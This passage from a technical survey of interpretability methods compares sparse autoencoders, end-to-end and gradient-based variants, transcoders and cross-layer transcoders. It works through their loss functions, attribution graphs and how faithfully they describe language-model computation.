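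Because the tests only count units, two hundred neurons and two hundred latents score the same even if one list is much easier to understand. The readability studies haven't settled which list that would be. In the agreement circuit, the automatic description of the layer-17 neuron's positive activations refers to words for qualities or categories. A person had to look at the texts to see that the neuron fires on plurals.

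## Training the dictionary to follow the model's computation

Most of the latents in these comparisons came from SAEs trained to copy activations. That training doesn't account for how the model later uses an activation, so other training methods might produce better latents. Since 2024, researchers have tried training on the model's output, using its gradients, and imitating whole MLP blocks.

### What the ordinary loss rewards

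Suppose an SAE can keep only one of two perpendicular directions in an activation. Replacing the content along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ with its average adds $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along $\mathbf{v}$. To first order, the resulting mean squared change in the output measure is $(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v})^2 \sigma^2$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of that measure with respect to the activation.

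| Direction | Variance | Gradient along it | Reconstruction error if dropped | Squared effect on output if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | 9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Number of the subject | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The SAE keeps the topic and drops the grammatical number, although the number matters far more to the choice between "are" and "is". An SAE has to leave some information out because its capacity is limited. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out that SAEs can use this capacity to split latents into ever narrower ones, whether or not the distinctions affect the output.

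In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and found that a vector's length was only weakly correlated with the change in loss. The effects of vectors of the same length could differ by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. The gradient usually predicted the effect better than length did, especially in later layers and when the added vector was small.

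### Training on the output

An end-to-end SAE learns from the model's output instead of the activation. During training, its reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the loss compares the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{p}$ with the original ones, $p$. Braun and colleagues also trained a version that has to match the residual stream at later layers. Its loss is

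$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}, p) + \lambda \sum_i f_i + \beta \sum_{k > \ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{r}^{(k)}\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the SAE's layer and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(k)}$ is the stream after layer $k$ when the model runs on the reconstruction. The purely end-to-end version omits the last term. The table compares three SAEs for a middle layer of GPT-2 small that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

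| Trained to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active latents, both new versions raised the loss less than half as much as the ordinary SAE. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the ordinary SAE did not noticeably improve when trained on twice as much data. In automated tests, the latents of the version that also matched later layers were at least as easy to interpret as those of the ordinary SAE.

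The purely end-to-end SAE's reconstructions led to much larger errors in the activations at every later layer than the ordinary SAE's did, even though the final predictions were equally good. In the earlier worked example, the activation was $(3, 2)$ and the gradient $(2, -1)$, which gives a measure of 4. A reconstruction of $(2, 0)$ also gives 4. The error, $(1, 2)$, has 38% of the activation's squared length but an attribution score of zero. Any later unit that takes the second coordinate as input would receive 0 instead of 2.

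Changing the random seed also gave quite different latents, so many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output. Adding the later-layer term largely fixed both problems. The errors in the last layers were about as small as with an ordinary SAE, and the latents were similar across seeds. This version required about nine more active latents per token than the purely end-to-end version.

An end-to-end SAE is therefore most useful to someone who plans to drop the error node. Keeping the node restores the original activation, but the node may then make up a large part of that activation.

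### Letting gradients choose the latents

The gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues still minimises reconstruction error but changes which latents can take part. A TopK SAE ranks latents by their encoder values $z_i$, but this one ranks them by

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i|\big)$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the next-token loss and $\beta$ sets how much the gradient counts. Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents have encoder values of 3 and 2. If the gradient terms $\beta\,|\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i|$ are 0.2 and 1, the totals are 3.6 and 4, so the weaker latent wins. Training then adjusts the directions of the chosen latents, which favours influential ones.

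On GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of their latents were inactive for long stretches, compared with 43% for TopK. The largest gain was in steering, where adding a latent's decoder direction raised the probability of the tokens it points towards by more than five times as much, on average, as it did with TopK SAEs. Human raters found the latents about as interpretable as TopK latents.

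The selection rule creates a problem for attribution. It depends on the next-token loss, and therefore on the word that actually comes next, so the same activation can switch on different latents in two texts that differ only after that point. The rule also selects latents partly by a quantity very close to an attribution score, so high scores among the selected latents are partly a result of the selection.

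### Transcoders

Both methods still describe an activation at one place in the model. Explaining how latents before an MLP block produce latents after it would require tracing their effects through thousands of neurons. The neurons' slopes change with the input, so a connection measured on one text may not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent. That measurement does not establish whether English surnames would also activate the later latent.

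A transcoder avoids the neurons by imitating the whole block. It has an encoder, a decoder and sparse latents like an SAE, but it reads the MLP block's input $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts its output. Its loss is

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

If transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the only thing between an earlier latent's decoder and a later latent's encoder at the same token is the residual stream, which just adds. Ignoring normalisation, latent $i$ contributes

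$$f_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$$

to the encoder value of a later latent $j$, where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the later latent's encoder vector. Suppose $\mathbf{v}_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{w}_j = (2, -1)$. The connection has a strength of 0.4 on every input. An activation of 3 contributes 1.2, and an activation of 5 contributes 2. Freezing attention and normalisation, as RelP does, makes those parts linear too.

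The fixed part lets researchers study a latent without reading the texts that activate it. In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues traced a latent's inputs back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fired on semicolons in citations such as "(Smith 2017; Jones 2021)", then confirmed this by checking the activating texts.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used transcoders for MLP blocks and SAEs for attention outputs. They proved that, with attention held fixed, the scores of the graph's starting points add up exactly to the activation of the latent under study. Computing these scores takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs several. But the starting points include reconstruction errors as well as the words of the prompt, so part of the total may have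 no interpretation.

They also changed how they prune the graph, stopping the gradient at a low-scoring latent as soon as the backward pass reaches it. Earlier latents then get no credit for effects that pass through that latent, which addresses the "orphaned" latents described earlier. On 20 name-picking prompts, this method recovered more of the output than ordinary pruning with the same number of nodes.

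The attribution is exact for the transcoders but not necessarily for the original model. If a transcoder produces the right MLP output by combining different intermediate quantities from those the MLP uses, the attribution describes a computation the model doesn't perform.

### Transcoders and SAEs at matched sparsity

An SAE trained on an MLP's output receives the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues found that, despite this harder task, transcoders in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models preserved the model's loss at least as well as SAEs with similar sparsity. In a blind check of 50 latents of each kind, they could interpret 41 from a transcoder and 38 from an SAE. However, they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

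In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) made a closer comparison, but on FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images from text. They gave transcoders and SAEs the same architecture and training set-up, then compared them in three layers, separately for text and image tokens. At matched sparsity, the transcoders' errors were similar or modestly smaller in all six settings. This suggests that predicting the block's output need not make reconstruction worse, though language models may behave differently.

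The attribution graphs still left much unexplained. For image latents, earlier latents contributed 46% of the value the graph was meant to explain, and error nodes, including branches the search had cut short, contributed 30%. For text latents, earlier latents contributed 84%.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that persists through the model can appear as a long chain of nearly identical latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

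$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \leq \ell} \sum_i f_i^{(k)}\,\mathbf{v}_i^{(k \to \ell)}$$

so each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it can write to.

An attribution graph for one prompt has nodes for the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. Each edge is a linear contribution like the one above, including any part that travels through attention. For example, when an 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the graph showed three main paths, which started from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each of these activated latents that promote the word's initial in its position in the acronym, and those latents supported a latent for "DAG".

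The graph doesn't show how the model computed where to attend, because the method freezes attention. "National" had little influence in the graph, possibly because its main role was to direct attention elsewhere.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its case studies include the Texas circuit that Arora and colleagues later looked for in neurons.

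Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on interpretability and reconstruction, and that both did much better than neurons. Their neuron baseline set every activation below a cutoff to zero, whereas Arora and colleagues later selected the neurons in their circuits by attribution to a particular output.

### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's output gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Small errors in one layer can grow as later layers build on them.

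To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant and freeze attention and normalisation. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. As with an SAE's error node, the outputs match even if the CLT is poor.

Suppose an MLP block computes $x^2$, and a transcoder has learned to output $x$ instead. At $x = 2$ the block gives 4 and the transcoder gives 2, so the error is 2 and the local replacement computes $x + 2$.

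| Input | Original block | Transcoder plus stored error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the prompt under study) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

To learn whether the two models work alike, one has to change something inside both and compare what happens.

Ameisen and colleagues compared how the two models responded to a change. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably with each further layer. Larger CLTs were worse at matching the size of the response, which the researchers suspect comes from freezing the normalisation. The graphs were more reliable for ranking how strongly one latent influences another. These influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the first latent.

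The evidence therefore supports using a graph to choose what to test, but not treating its edge weights as effect sizes in the original model.

### Skipping a step

The ability to write to many layers can cause CLTs to misdescribe a model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, while the CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1. This makes the CLT's graph easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement really happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

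A CLT can skip a step that the model performs. For example, one network built by hand takes four inputs and computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Its first-layer latents fired on whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Ablating the comparisons in the real network removes the answer, but the CLT's circuit predicts that the answer would remain.

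The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty on a latent depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating its decoder directions for all layers. One latent that writes to four layers with a direction of length 1 in each has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate latents that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. Extending an active early latent to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there.

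The hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs, so memorising combinations is unusually easy. Evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. This fits the shortcut explanation, but nobody knows the correct circuit well enough to check it.

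### A task with a partly known mechanism

One task in GPT-2 small has an earlier account to compare with. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should predict a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues traced much of this ability to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with the neurons in the most important MLP block, keeping only the units whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. The advantage disappeared at 24 units, where performance fell sharply because the 24th latent promoted all years about equally. Ranking by variance may also have understated how well the neurons could do, since a better ranking made neuron circuits much smaller in later agreement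 experiments.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT with about 590,000 latents on the same task. It found latents that promote larger numbers, some of which also fired before large prices and percentages. Finding them did not require the laborious interventions of the original study.

The details matched less well. One of the most influential latents promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, which is more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A different latent promoted even numbers after odd ones and fired in phrases such as "pros and cons". An influential latent also promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

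These differences could mean that the CLT solves the task by a different route, but they could also come from Goodfire's methods. Goodfire selected the latents using one prompt, while the original study combined many, so some of the latents may be specific to 1711. Goodfire also measured only each latent's direct effect on the output, which may not suit latents that write to several layers. The replication is good evidence that a CLT can find relevant parts of a mechanism, but weak evidence that it recovers the mechanism itself.

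### Whether the trade-off disappears

The new training methods reduce some drawbacks of using latents, but they mostly replace one risk with another. The main risk with an ordinary SAE is losing information that the model uses. A dictionary trained to match outputs loses less of this information, but it may produce the answer in a way the model does not, and the training loss can't be used to detect this.

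Braun and colleagues defend training on the output by arguing that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance. This is reasonable if the explanations are otherwise equally accurate, but their end-to-end SAE matched an ordinary one on loss while producing later-layer activations very different from the original model's. Their version with the later-layer term is a better compromise because it constrains those activations as well as the output.

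That term still compares the models only on ordinary text. One could also ablate parts of the model during training and penalise the dictionary when its predictions don't change in the same way. The CLT for the hand-built network would fail this test, because the CLT's answer does not depend on the intermediate comparisons. The test is unnecessary for neurons inside the MLP block, because the block's output is computed from them.
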